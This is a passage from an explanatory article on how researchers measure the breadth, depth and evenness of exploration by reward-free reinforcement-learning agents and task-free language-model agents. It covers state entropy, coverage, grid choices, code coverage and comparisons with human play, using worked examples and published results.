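# Measuring how broadly agents explore when they receive no external reward

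## What is an agent with no external reward, and why is its exploration hard to score?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts on its environment one step at a time and gets something back after each step. The environment may be a maze, a video game or a folder of files. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a wheeled robot's position, speed and heading. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent acts again. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines it formally as a rule that gives each available action a probability in every state.

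Most research on exploration comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number, the reward, at each step and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over time. Usually the environment's designer writes the rule that produces the reward, which measures how well the agent is doing at a task the designer picked, such as scoring points in a game or chopping blocks of wood. This is called external reward, or "extrinsic" reward in most papers.

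Some agents do without it. One reason is practical. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, point out that hand-written rewards take time and money and are easy to get wrong, while children learn a great deal by crawling around and playing with whatever they find. Another reason is that many external rewards are sparse: if the only reward in a maze lies behind the last door, an agent that moves at random may never meet it, and so has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore began to supply an intrinsic reward, a number computed from the agent's own experience with no reference to a task. Often they add the two:

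total reward = external reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Delete the external term and the agent has only its own experience to learn from. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, define this reward-free setting by what remains: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a distribution of starting points. Nothing in that list says what the agent should achieve. Its exploration, meaning whatever it does to find out what the environment contains and how it responds, is all there is to evaluate.

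### What an intrinsic reward can consist of

The simplest kind of intrinsic reward is novelty, computed from visit counts. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) uses the formula 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. The reward is 1 after one visit, 1/2 after four and 1/10 after a hundred, so the agent earns more by going to states it has visited less often.

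With a prediction-error reward, the agent uses a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its reward is the size of the model's error. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward, but a source of pure randomness stays unpredictable and keeps yielding it, so the agent can get stuck in front of one.

Information gain addresses this problem by rewarding the agent for how much an observation changes its model, regardless of the size of the prediction error. A fair die is always hard to predict, but after a few thousand throws, another throw barely changes the agent's estimate of the odds. Learning progress is a related reward that measures how fast prediction error or failure on an activity is falling. It is near zero for activities the agent has mastered or cannot learn, and high only for those in between.

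Empowerment measures an agent's control over what it observes. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action and its next observation, so it grows with the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. An agent with four buttons that each light a different lamp has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. It has zero if all four buttons light the same lamp, or if each press lights a lamp at random.

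The last family of methods learns distinct skills. In DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), the best-known of these, the agent receives a random label at the start of each episode and acts according to it. A second network predicts the label from the states the agent visits, and the reward is high when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The agent therefore learns a set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart. However, DIAYN did not promote exploration when Kayal and colleagues ran it in MiniGrid, a suite of small grid mazes, partly because an agent can make its behaviours easy to distinguish without spreading its visits across the maze.

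Papers draw the boundaries between these families differently, so a reader comparing two papers has to check the formulas rather than the labels. Kayal and colleagues group counts, prediction error and information gain as "knowledge-based" and class skill learning as "competence-based". Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, count empowerment as a form of competence. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) classes improvement of the agent's model as learning progress, while others call roughly the same thing information gain.

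### Agents that nobody trains during the run

A newer kind of agent, a large language model running in a loop, has no intrinsic reward either. The model produces text, some of which triggers tools, such as reading a file or moving a simulated body. The results come back as more text, and the model continues. A user normally supplies a task, but in a task-free run nobody does. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave such agents the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want" and invoked them again after each response.

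A curiosity-trained agent changes its policy to raise a number, so someone has already decided what counts as progress, such as rarity or surprise. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) make this contrast in *Is this machine playing?* and ask what an already capable agent does without such a signal. They left theirs on a simulated island. The model's weights stay fixed during the run, while notes accumulate in text files. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) observe in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* that curiosity methods attach a reward to each action, while a language-model agent can write out a whole goal in a sentence.

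Both kinds of agent present much the same measurement problem. A run produces a long log of states and actions, perhaps with some text, but no score for how good the exploration was. The task-free agent has no number at all, and the curiosity-trained agent has only its own training objective. In 2020, Matusch and colleagues described the evaluation of agents without tasks as an open research challenge, and in 2025, Nachkov and colleagues used nearly the same words about language-model agents.

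The prompt can also affect how widely an agent explores. Szeider's prompt also told the agents that they were "designed for continuous exploration". Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent looked through the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to, and even then it often read the same files in a loop. So if an agent without a task explores widely, it may partly be following instructions, and an evaluator has to vary the prompt to learn about the agent itself.

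### Why an agent's own objective cannot rank it

An invented example shows what goes wrong when we score an agent trained on novelty by how much novelty it found.

A building has eight rooms. Seven are bare, and the eighth is a workshop with the panel described above, four buttons wired to four lamps. Two agents start in the workshop with 80 minutes each. The novelty agent spends ten minutes in every room, while the empowerment agent stays in the workshop and presses buttons. An evaluator who counts rooms visited gets 8 for the novelty agent and 1 for the empowerment agent. An evaluator who averages empowerment over the 80 minutes, counting button presses but not doors, gets 2 bits for the empowerment agent and 0.25 for the novelty agent, which had 2 bits for ten minutes and zero for seventy. Both sets of scores are correct, but they rank the agents in opposite orders. They also tell the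 evaluators nothing new, because each result follows from the agents' training objectives and could have been predicted before the run.

Mantiuk and colleagues simulated agents on a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent trained on information gain found the most states, but often slid into the lava while learning how the ice behaved. An agent trained on empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died. Whether the empowerment agent explored badly or sensibly kept control depends on which objective one already favours.

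The same reversal appears at larger scale in data from Matusch and colleagues. They recorded 100 million frames of play per agent in each of several Atari games and computed the same measures for every agent. The table shows three of their agents in the submarine game Seaquest. Input entropy is high when an agent has seen many different screens about equally often.

| Agent in Seaquest | Input entropy | Empowerment | Game reward per step |
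|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on a novelty reward (RND) | 17.00 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Trained only on the game's score (PPO) | 12.68 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Random actions | 12.42 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

Of the three agents, the novelty-trained one ranks first on entropy but last on every other measure, behind an agent that presses buttons at random. Matusch and colleagues say that high entropy is expected from such agents because they maximise a form of input entropy.

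Most test environments are games, so the game's score, hidden from the agent, could serve as a neutral measure of exploration. This works tolerably well in a game like Mario, where going forward both reveals new scenery and earns points. It fails where an environment allows many possible tasks, because the score measures only one of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, ladders and keys, the agent that Matusch and colleagues trained purely on prediction error had a game reward of zero to four decimal places. Yet it had the highest empowerment of the seven agents and saw a more varied set of screens than the random agent did.

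Exploration scores can also be circular in favour of agents with an external reward, when a score measures nearly the same thing as the reward. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and trained agents in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. One agent received a hand-made reward for unlocking the game's achievements. It did about as well as the adults on just one of the five exploration scores, the average number of achievements per episode, which was the score closest to its reward.

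However, training an agent on a measure does not guarantee that it will score well on it. Another agent in that study, APT, was rewarded for state entropy but scored below the other trained agents on every information measure, including entropy, which Lidayan and colleagues call surprising. Part of the explanation is probably that the reward and the evaluation used different entropies. APT's reward used an abstract representation of the game, while the researchers counted two moments as the same state if the player faced the same kind of object with the same inventory and the same change in health, food or energy. Such a rule is called a state abstraction, and every count of states depends on one. This case suggests that evaluators can learn little from a high score on an agent's own objective, but that a low score means either the training failed or the reward and the evaluation measured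 different things.

A fair comparison therefore needs a measure that neither agent trained on. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proposes one that compares agents by how well their recorded experience could substitute for experience they never had. More often, researchers use several imperfect measures side by side.

### Breadth, depth and evenness

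Measures of exploration give conflicting results partly because exploring "widely" can refer to at least three quantities. Breadth is how many different things the agent has reached. Depth is how far it has gone along a single sequence in which each step depends on the one before. Evenness is how equally it has divided its time.

In the building example, the right pattern of lamps might open a drawer containing a key that starts a lathe. If the empowerment agent gets the lathe running, it has a breadth of only one room but far more depth than the novelty agent. Another agent might look into each of the seven bare rooms for one minute and spend the other 73 minutes in the workshop. Its breadth would be eight rooms, the same as the novelty agent's, but its time would be spread much less evenly.

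Methods can have the same coverage but different entropy. In the grid worlds of Yang and colleagues, every method they compared reached full coverage, meaning that it visited every reachable place at least once. But the entropy of the visits differed substantially between methods, and some spent most of their time in a few corners.

Depth is harder to score because someone has to define which discoveries build on which. Crafter does this by arranging its achievements in a tree, where a player needs wood before a table and a table before a pickaxe. Lidayan and colleagues scored breadth by how much of the tree a player had filled in, level by level, and depth by the furthest level reached. The two scores rose together among the children (a correlation of 0.51) but not among the 24 adults, whose correlation of −0.27 was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute the children's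 correlation mainly to the weakest players, who scored low on both measures. Among competent players, some built on what they had and others collected unrelated discoveries, a difference that a single exploration score would hide.

The distinction needs another form for language-model agents, because they can encounter many things without acting on them. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) measures breadth by everything the environment has shown the agent, such as every link on a page, and depth by only what the agent then opened or handled. The method needs hand-written rules for each environment to recognise these items.

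### The kinds of evidence in use

The most direct evidence of exploration is how many distinct states or places the agent visited and how evenly it spread its visits. These visit counts are easy to read, but a count of rooms in one game cannot be used in an environment that has no rooms.

Researchers can compute general information measures, such as information gain and empowerment, from any agent's log, whatever the agent trained on. But Matusch and colleagues note that it can be unclear what behaviour a high value corresponds to.

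Resemblance to people takes human players as the reference and asks how far the situations the agent met overlap with the ones they met.

An agent's switching patterns show how long it stays with an activity that no longer yields anything new, and what it turns to next. Researchers often call this loss of interest "boredom". The term refers to a signal or a behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

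An evaluator can measure how useful the exploration was by giving the agent a scored task after the free period and comparing its result with that of an agent that had no free period. But someone has to choose the tasks, and the choice favours agents that happened to practise something similar.

Coding an agent's activity is a method borrowed from the study of animal behaviour. An observer, now often another language model, labels each stretch of the activity log as building, climbing, resting and so on, and the evaluator counts the labels. Cloos and colleagues, who used this method, point out that a fixed list of labels limits how much diversity it can measure.

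## How is the spread of visited states counted?

To count visits, an evaluator needs a log of the run and a state abstraction. If the log has N steps and the agent was in state s on n(s) of them, then p(s) = n(s)/N is the share of steps it spent there. Three common measures use these shares.

Coverage is the number of states the agent visits at least once, so repeat visits to a state don't increase it. Researchers often report it as a percentage of all the states that exist, or of those the agent could have reached.

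State entropy measures how evenly the agent spread its time:

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

where the sum runs over the visited states. H is zero for an agent that never left its first state. For an agent that divided its time equally among K states it is ln K, the highest value that K states allow. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats, a unit few people can picture, so it helps to turn the result back into a count:

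D = exp(H)

D is the effective number of states, meaning the number of equally visited states that would give the same entropy. Papers on exploration more often report normalised entropy, which is H divided by its maximum possible value and so runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose two agents spend 1,000 steps each in a building with ten rooms. Agent A spends 910 steps in one room and 10 in each of the other nine. Agent B spends 200 steps in each of five rooms and never enters the rest. The entropy of A's visits is 0.50 nats, of which the most visited room contributes −0.91 × ln 0.91 = 0.086 and each other room contributes −0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.046. The entropy of B's visits is ln 5 = 1.61 nats.

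| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (rooms) | 10 | 5 |
| State entropy (nats) | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Effective number of rooms | 1.6 | 5 |

A has twice B's coverage but less than a third of its effective number of rooms. Which agent explored more widely depends on what one wants to know. A has seen everything that ten steps in each room can show, while B never entered half the building. But B has plenty of experience in five rooms, and A has that much in only one. A low effective number isn't always a fault, since ten steps may be enough for a bare room.

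### Full coverage, uneven visits

This happened in the grid worlds of Yang and colleagues, where every method tied on coverage but not on entropy. Their own method, SUN, sends the agent to places that are both rarely visited and within reach. They compared it with random exploration and with AdaGoal and DISCOVER, two earlier methods that also pick goals for the agent.

The table gives averages over all but one of the researchers' environments, which also include control tasks and robot mazes. The figures cover all of training, so a method that spreads out early scores higher than one that gets there late. The last column, added here for scale, converts each entropy to the effective number of cells it would represent on a 50-by-50 grid. The researchers divide two-dimensional continuous spaces into grids of this size.

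| Method | Coverage | Normalised entropy | Effective cells out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 | about 1,060 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 | about 780 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 | about 650 |
| Random exploration | 0.402 | 0.705 | about 250 |

Normalised entropy is logarithmic, so it makes the gaps look small. SUN scores 0.891 and random exploration scores 0.705, which would be a fourfold difference in the effective number of cells visited.

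AdaGoal and DISCOVER are nearly tied on coverage, but AdaGoal tends to have higher entropy. If one picks a run of each in the same environment, AdaGoal has the higher coverage with probability 0.51 and the higher entropy with probability 0.60. The interval around the entropy figure (0.55 to 0.65) excludes a tie.

However, higher entropy is not always better. Pendulum, a task with a swinging rod, was the only environment where SUN's entropy fell during training. The rod needs momentum to reach some positions, and the agent can build momentum only by swinging repeatedly through the same slow positions. Each visit to a rare state therefore requires many visits to common ones. An agent's entropy would fall for the same reason in a building where it had to pass through one long hall to reach each remote room.

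Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, built small grid worlds around bottlenecks of this kind. In one, corridors join a middle room to rooms on each side. They trained five existing methods there, including the novelty method RND and the entropy method APT, then examined everything the agent had visited during training and 50 trajectories from a single saved version of its policy. Several of the methods visited many regions over the course of training, but the policy at any one moment often kept to one region. As a room becomes familiar, its reward fades and the policy moves on. The agent's model may later forget the room, which makes it rewarding again.

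Suppose Agent B spends its first 200 steps in one room, the next 200 in another, and so on. The whole log has an effective number of 5, but every 200-step block has an effective number of 1. Counts over the whole log can hide this because the three measures don't depend on the order of visits. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to count visits in the training log, which suits someone who wants varied data, or under the final policy, which suits someone who wants an agent that still moves among many states.

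Pratticò and colleagues want the second, and their method, ROVER, trains the policy to lower a different quantity, Σ p(s)², which is the probability that the agent is in the same state at two randomly chosen moments. This probability is 0.83 for agent A and 0.20 for agent B. Its inverse is another kind of effective number, 1.2 for A and 5 for B, and it gives even less weight to rarely visited rooms than exp(H) does. ROVER also uses a softer version in which two states count as partly the same if the agent's learned representations of them are similar.

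In their tests, ROVER's final policy could revisit a whole maze in roughly a tenth of the steps that exploring it from scratch had taken. The researchers designed these environments to provoke the failure, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is elsewhere.

### What changes when states are continuous

A robot's position is a set of real numbers, and the robot almost never returns to exactly the same position. If every distinct position counts as a separate state, each state is visited once. Every agent's coverage then equals its number of steps, and its visits are perfectly even, so the counts can't show which agent explored more broadly. Researchers have several ways to avoid this problem.

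The most common method is to divide the space into grid cells and count cells as if they were rooms. The result depends on cell size. Suppose the room agent A visited most is a hall with 91 workbenches, and A spent ten steps at each. If the evaluator counts benches instead of the hall, A has visited 100 places for ten steps each, and its effective number rises from 1.6 to 100. B stood still in the middle of each of its five rooms, so its effective number stays at 5, and A now ranks above B even though the log is the same.

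Grids also become unmanageable as dimensions are added. With 50 bins per axis, a grid has 2,500 cells in two dimensions and about 39 trillion in eight. Yang and colleagues estimated entropy from distances between points instead of a grid for their one eight-dimensional environment, a simulated lunar lander.

A measure that takes less computation is the average side length of the bounding box, the smallest box that contains all the visited points and has sides parallel to the axes. A robot that crosses a room once along the diagonal gets the same value as one that has been everywhere in it.

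A third option is to add up the variances of the visited points along each axis. This sum is the trace of the covariance matrix, and papers on exploration call it the "nuclear norm" measure. The measure grows with the points' distance from their average, so an agent can score high without visiting much of the space. On an axis from 0 to 1, an agent that spreads its time evenly has a variance of 1/12, while an agent that splits its time equally between the two ends has a variance of 1/4, three times as much.

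Nearest-neighbour estimates look at how crowded the visited points are. For a point x, the evaluator finds the distance R to its k-th nearest neighbour among n points. The estimated density in d dimensions is

q(x) = k / (n × V × Rᵈ)

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions this means k points inside a circle of area πR², as a share of all n points. If the neighbours are far away, the density is low and the agent has been there rarely. Averaging −ln q(x) over the points gives an estimate of the entropy without any grid.

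### An early test on artificial data

These measures got an early comparison in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2020). The researchers generated artificial data inside a 25-dimensional box, so that they knew in advance what a good measure ought to show. They also proposed a measure of their own, uniform relative entropy:

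X = −D(U‖Q) − D(Q‖U)

Here Q is the distribution of the agent's visits, U is the uniform distribution over the box, and D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over points drawn from P. X is zero when the visits are perfectly even and negative otherwise. The first term drops sharply when the agent misses places, and the second term drops sharply when the agent crowds into a few places.

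In the ten-room building, X for agent A is −1.85 − 1.80 = −3.65. For agent B it is minus infinity, because B spent no time in five rooms and the first term has no lower limit. This measure therefore ranks A above B, the opposite of the ranking by effective number, although both measure evenness. With continuous data the estimates stay finite, but unvisited places still lower them considerably.

Hollenstein and colleagues estimated X in two ways. The first uses the nearest-neighbour density above. The second mixes the agent's points with evenly scattered ones and counts how many of each kind lie near a given point. They ran each test ten times.

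| Artificial data | What a good measure should show | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Even cloud growing from 1% to 150% of the box, with stray points moved back to the walls | A rise to a peak near 100%, then a fall | Only X with the mixing estimate showed the fall |
| One bell-shaped cloud getting wider | A steady rise towards even coverage | X rose towards zero, as it should |
| Two bell-shaped clouds getting wider | A steady rise | The bounding box soon reached its maximum, and the covariance trace fell at one stage |
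| Two clouds of fixed width moving apart | A rise, a level stretch, then a fall near the walls | The bounding box and the covariance trace ignored the empty space in between |

The researchers found no intuitive reason for the fall in the covariance trace. One possible explanation is that two separate clumps of visited states can have a higher variance than an even spread, so the trace may drop as the clumps widen and fill the gap between them.

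Grid cells also failed in 25 dimensions. The researchers chose the number of cells so that each would hold about five points if the points were evenly spread, and rounded up. For any realistic amount of data, this rule cuts each axis in half, giving 2²⁵ (about 34 million) cells, so almost every point has a cell to itself. A tiny cloud of points at the centre of the box straddles the dividing line on every axis, so its points occupy as many cells as points spread across the whole box would.

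The mixing estimate did best in the first test, but in the last test it hit a built-in limit and the density estimate seemed to work better. The choice of estimator can change the result, so a report of X is incomplete unless it names the estimator.

The test is limited because no agent produced the data and all 25 dimensions behaved alike, which a robot's dimensions rarely do. The measure also treats an even spread as the ideal, which requires a state space with known bounds. Pratticò and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to achieve an even spread, and that in an unbounded space one may not exist. Hollenstein and colleagues themselves suggest replacing U when something is known about where the useful states lie.

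### The grid on the floor

Most papers on skill discovery, the family of methods that includes DIAYN, still count visited cells in a grid, usually over only two dimensions. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) compared its method with eleven earlier ones on simulated robots, and later papers have followed its scoring method. For Ant, a four-legged robot, it divides the floor into cells and counts the cells the robot's body enters. For HalfCheetah, which can only run forwards and backwards, it counts cells along a line.

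There are two measures of coverage. Policy coverage counts the cells that the current skills reach in an evaluation. Total coverage counts every cell that any training trajectory has entered so far. Park and colleagues used total coverage when comparing against methods built purely for exploration because it is more favorable to those methods, which may visit different places at different times in training, as in the bottleneck experiments.

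The exploration methods failed to cover the floor in Ant, whose state has 29 dimensions. The agents' movements looked mostly chaotic. The researchers attribute this to the practically endless combinations of joint angles and positions, which let an agent keep finding new postures without moving across the floor.

METRA gets around this by learning a small map of the state space in which distance reflects the number of steps between states. The agent is rewarded for travelling far on this map in the direction of its skill vector, which replaces DIAYN's label. A leg can swing through its whole range in a few steps, while crossing the floor takes many, so the map mostly records position. This makes METRA good at covering the floor. The floor grid therefore measures roughly what METRA's objective rewards, even though nobody tells the agent which variables are its coordinates.

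In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) draw 48 skills at random, run each for a fixed time and report the share of floor cells visited. For Ant, they count only cells in a square running from −30 to 30 on each axis. They say this avoids counting irrelevant areas, since their later tasks never require the robot to leave the square. The choice is reasonable, but it excludes any exploration outside the square, so a score for exploration without a task depends partly on the tasks that follow.

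*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) counts the states an agent could reach rather than those it visited. From a given start, the researchers run every possible chain of, say, four skills and record the fraction of states in which at least one chain ends. They repeat this for other chain lengths, plot the fraction against chain length, and take the area under the curve. In a four-room environment, skills that each change only one variable scored about three times as high as ordinary skills. This measure is useful for comparing skill sets, but it doesn't show whether the agent would choose to go to those states.

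### The chosen axes decide the result

A floor grid doesn't measure what a robot does with its limbs. With one set of skills, METRA's agent learned to do a backflip and to hold a still posture. Neither moves it to a new part of the floor, so neither adds much to its coverage, although anyone watching would call them new behaviours.

*Exploration by Running Away from the Past* (Le Tolguenec, Besse and colleagues, 2024) tests two versions of RAMP, a method that rewards an agent for being in states unlike its past ones. The first version uses a divergence that treats all differences between states alike, while the second uses a distance based on how many steps separate two states, much as METRA does. The paper measures how widely each version explores by the position of the robot's body, and reports the score as a percentage of the best single run by any method.

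On Ant, the first version scored 1.2 and the second 78.35. A standard learning algorithm with no exploration bonus scored 4.4, higher than the first version. Le Tolguenec and colleagues explain that an agent can satisfy the first objective just by moving its joints, because new joint positions are new states. If they had scored the agents on joint positions, the gap would probably have been much smaller, and the order might have changed.

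A further experiment suggests that the low score did not come from an inability to learn. With an added external reward for moving, the first version earned slightly more than the second in total across five robots.

*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024), the same group's paper on another method, LEADS, used different axes in different environments. It counted the gripper's position for a robot arm that reaches, the puck's position for an arm that pushes a puck, and joint angles for a robot finger that turns an object. The rankings also changed between environments. The entropy-based method SMM beat DIAYN 100 to 81.4 in an easy maze but lost 22.3 to 68.2 on the reaching arm. LEADS had the highest average on the reaching arm and the puck, but another method led on the finger. The environments differ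 in more than their axes, so the axes alone can't explain these reversals. Still, counting the puck rather than the gripper reflects a judgement, made before any counting starts, that moving objects matters more than moving the arm.

These percentages are also relative to the best run in the comparison. A score of 90 means 90% of the best run's result, not 90% coverage of the space. Adding a stronger agent would lower the other agents' scores even if their behaviour stayed the same.

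Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Curriculum for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, object that choosing axes or cells takes prior knowledge of the environment, which defeats the purpose of learning without supervision. They instead score agents by a nearest-neighbour entropy over the states. In a tree-shaped maze, APT averaged 1,397 on this score and ICM, a method based on prediction error, averaged 1,215. But the plotted paths show that APT mostly thickened its tracks near the start, while ICM reached more distant branches along thin lines. Even without a grid, the score involves a choice of what to reward, because it combines reach and thickness into one number, and here it favoured thickness. APT also trains on a version of the same formula.

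### Code coverage in web applications

When an agent explores software such as a website, we can decide what is new by recording which parts of its code have run. Floor cells and joint angles don't make sense there, and counting distinct screens doesn't work well. Yang and colleagues note that almost every image an agent sees is unique, which makes visit counts nearly uniform.

Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, use this in online shops, travel sites, video sites and other web applications. At each step t they add up how many lines, branches, statements and functions of the application's JavaScript have run at least once:

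C(t) = lines + branches + statements + functions

A step counts as novel if the total C(t) is higher than C(t − 1). The total carries over when the browser goes back to the start page, so an agent can't earn credit twice by repeating itself. The score for a session is the number of novel steps out of 50.

JAMEL, a language-model agent, was trained on runs from 86 applications and tested on ten others. It averaged 20.7 novel steps, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 20.9 with screenshots and 19.9 without. Two smaller open models for operating apps averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Unlike the other agents, JAMEL had trained on examples selected by this same measure, so part of its lead over the small models may come from having learned to score well on it.

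The score counts the actions that run new code, so it doesn't measure the share of the code that the agent reached. Suppose one agent opens five large new sections of a shop, each with hundreds of new lines, and another makes twenty clicks that each run one new line. The first agent scores 5 and the second scores 20, even though the first reached far more code.

Code is also an unusual state abstraction because different pages, such as those for a kettle and a novel, may run exactly the same code. An agent that browses a thousand products can therefore look as if it stopped exploring after the first. Applications also differ in how much there is to find. On the video site Youku, every agent levelled off early, which Tian and colleagues thought was probably due to a lack of interactive depth. A low score there can't be compared directly with a low score in a large shop.

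## Do novelty, information gain and empowerment track how people explore?

A floor grid is useful only once someone has decided that position on the floor matters. Novelty, information gain and empowerment need less preparation, but a value such as an empowerment of 0.4 is hard to interpret. Two research groups have therefore compared these measures with human play. Matusch and colleagues asked whether agents that score high on the measures see the same things as human players. Lidayan and colleagues asked whether people who get further in a game score higher on them.

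### Three measures from one log

Researchers usually study an intrinsic objective by training an agent on it, which is slow. Matusch and colleagues instead recorded a varied set of agents once and computed every measure on every recording.

Seven agents played three Atari games: Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one (PPO) learned from the game's score. The other four came from two methods, RND (which rewards novelty) and ICM (which rewards prediction error), each trained once on its intrinsic reward alone and once with the game's score added. Every agent played 100 million frames of each game. The fourth environment was Minecraft, a 3D world of blocks, where the task was to chop wood. Minecraft runs more slowly, so only the five agents other than ICM played it, for 12 million frames each. The recordings total about 2.1 billion steps.

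Full-size frames rarely repeat exactly, so the researchers shrank each one to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of grey and counted identical results as the same state. These images are crude but still show roughly where the ball or the fish is. The researchers then calculated all three measures from a table of counts N(x, a, x′), the number of times the agent saw image x, took action a and saw image x′ next.

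For novelty, the researchers used input entropy, which is simply state entropy with the shrunken images as states.

For information gain, the evaluator imagines a learner that knows nothing about what follows each action, and calculates how far the log would narrow its beliefs:

I = Σ H[Dir(1)] − Σ H[Dir(1 + N)]

The sums run over all image-action pairs. Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Dir(1) treats every possible set of probabilities for the next image as equally likely, and Dir(1 + N) is the belief after including the observed counts N. H is the entropy of the belief, which falls as the learner becomes more certain.

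Under this formula, an agent keeps earning credit for repeating an action. For example, a switch might have two possible outcomes, lamp on or lamp off, but always turn the lamp on. One press lowers the entropy of the belief by 0.19 nats, and a thousand presses lower it by 5.9. An agent that tries ten such switches once each gains only 1.9 nats, about a third of what another agent gains by pressing a single switch a thousand times, even though the first agent has plainly found out more.

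Matusch and colleagues had good reason to worry about this. Over 80% of the image-action pairs in their recordings led to only one next image, so a single try usually showed the only image that pair led to. They therefore replaced each count with 1 if the transition had ever occurred and 0 if it hadn't. The thousand presses are then worth 0.19 nats, and the ten switches are still worth 1.9 nats.

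Empowerment is

E = H(a | x) − H(a | x, x′)

The first term is how hard it is to guess the agent's action from the current image. The second is how hard that guess remains after seeing the next image. The difference is large if the agent varies its actions and each action has a recognisable effect. At the workshop panel, an agent that presses all four buttons equally often scores the full 2 bits, because the lit lamp shows which button it pressed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same quantity as the variety of next states minus the unpredictability that remains once the action is known.

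An agent that presses only one of the four buttons scores zero, even though the panel offers it just as much control. The formula measures the influence an agent used, while another version measures the influence it could have had, by taking the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) call these effective and potential empowerment in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. The difference matters when comparing studies, because Matusch and colleagues computed effective empowerment and Lidayan and colleagues computed potential empowerment.

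### Overlap with human players

For the human side, Matusch and colleagues took existing recordings of people playing the same games, about 250,000 frames for each Atari game and 460,000 for Minecraft, and shrank them in the same way. Their measure of human similarity is

S = (images seen by both the agent and the people) / (images seen by either)

The overlap score is 1 if the agent and the people saw exactly the same images and 0 if they saw none of the same images. The researchers didn't compare actions, because the agents' version of the games sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, and the people's version did not.

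The table gives the correlations over all 26 combinations of agent and game.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

All three measures correlate more strongly with human similarity than with the game's score. The score has a correlation of 0.67 with human similarity, which is lower than the correlations for entropy and information gain and about the same as the one for empowerment. Matusch and colleagues conclude that someone who wants an agent to behave like a human player should consider intrinsic objectives before the usual task rewards.

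Entropy and information gain also correlate at 0.95 with each other, so they are nearly the same measure in these games. Empowerment correlates less with either (0.66 with entropy and 0.55 with information gain), and the researchers suggest combining it with one of them. Mantiuk and colleagues later did so, adding or multiplying empowerment and information gain. They argued that an agent needs a model of its environment to calculate its empowerment, and that information gain improves that model.

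### Leaving out the agent that does nothing

The pooled correlations are statistically significant, but their 26 points are not fully independent. Each point is one agent's value in one environment, and the same seven agents appear across the four environments. A single environment has only seven points, or five in Minecraft, and Matusch and colleagues say that correlations within one environment are for exploratory analysis only.

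The agent that does nothing is a bigger problem, because it comes last, or ties for last, on every measure in every game. Any two measures on which it scores far below the rest will correlate, however the other agents rank. Matusch and colleagues made their data and code public, and their paper lists every agent's value on every measure, so the correlations can be recalculated without this agent. In the table, the first number is the published correlation with human similarity, and the second is calculated from the same published values without the do-nothing agent.

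| Measure | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.96 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.62 | 0.83 → 0.05 |
| Information gain | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.68 | 0.65 → −0.08 |
| Empowerment | 0.93 → 0.32 | 0.44 → −0.74 | 0.56 → −0.45 |

Entropy and information gain still track human-like play in Breakout, but less well in Seaquest and not at all in Montezuma's Revenge. Empowerment's correlation with human-like play turns negative in two of the three games. Six agents are far too few to take a correlation like −0.74 seriously, and the published figures rest on only seven. I wouldn't call the measures useless, but they seem much better at separating active agents from idle ones than at showing which of two active agents plays more like a person.

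In Montezuma's Revenge, RND with the game's score added to its reward was by far the most human-like agent, but its entropy was only middling.

The paper gives the Minecraft similarities to only one digit, which is too coarse for the same calculation, but their order is still informative. Among the four agents that moved, the one with the highest human similarity (RND without the score) had the lowest entropy. The random agent had the highest entropy and information gain. Its entropy of 16.23 nats corresponds to about 11 million effective images in a run of 12 million frames, so nearly every frame counted as new. Matusch and colleagues attribute this to the agent turning the camera at random, which produces many different-looking images of the same few trees. They expect grouping images by meaning to lower the random agent's information gain.

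The finding for information gain also depends on the formula. Matusch and colleagues tried four versions.

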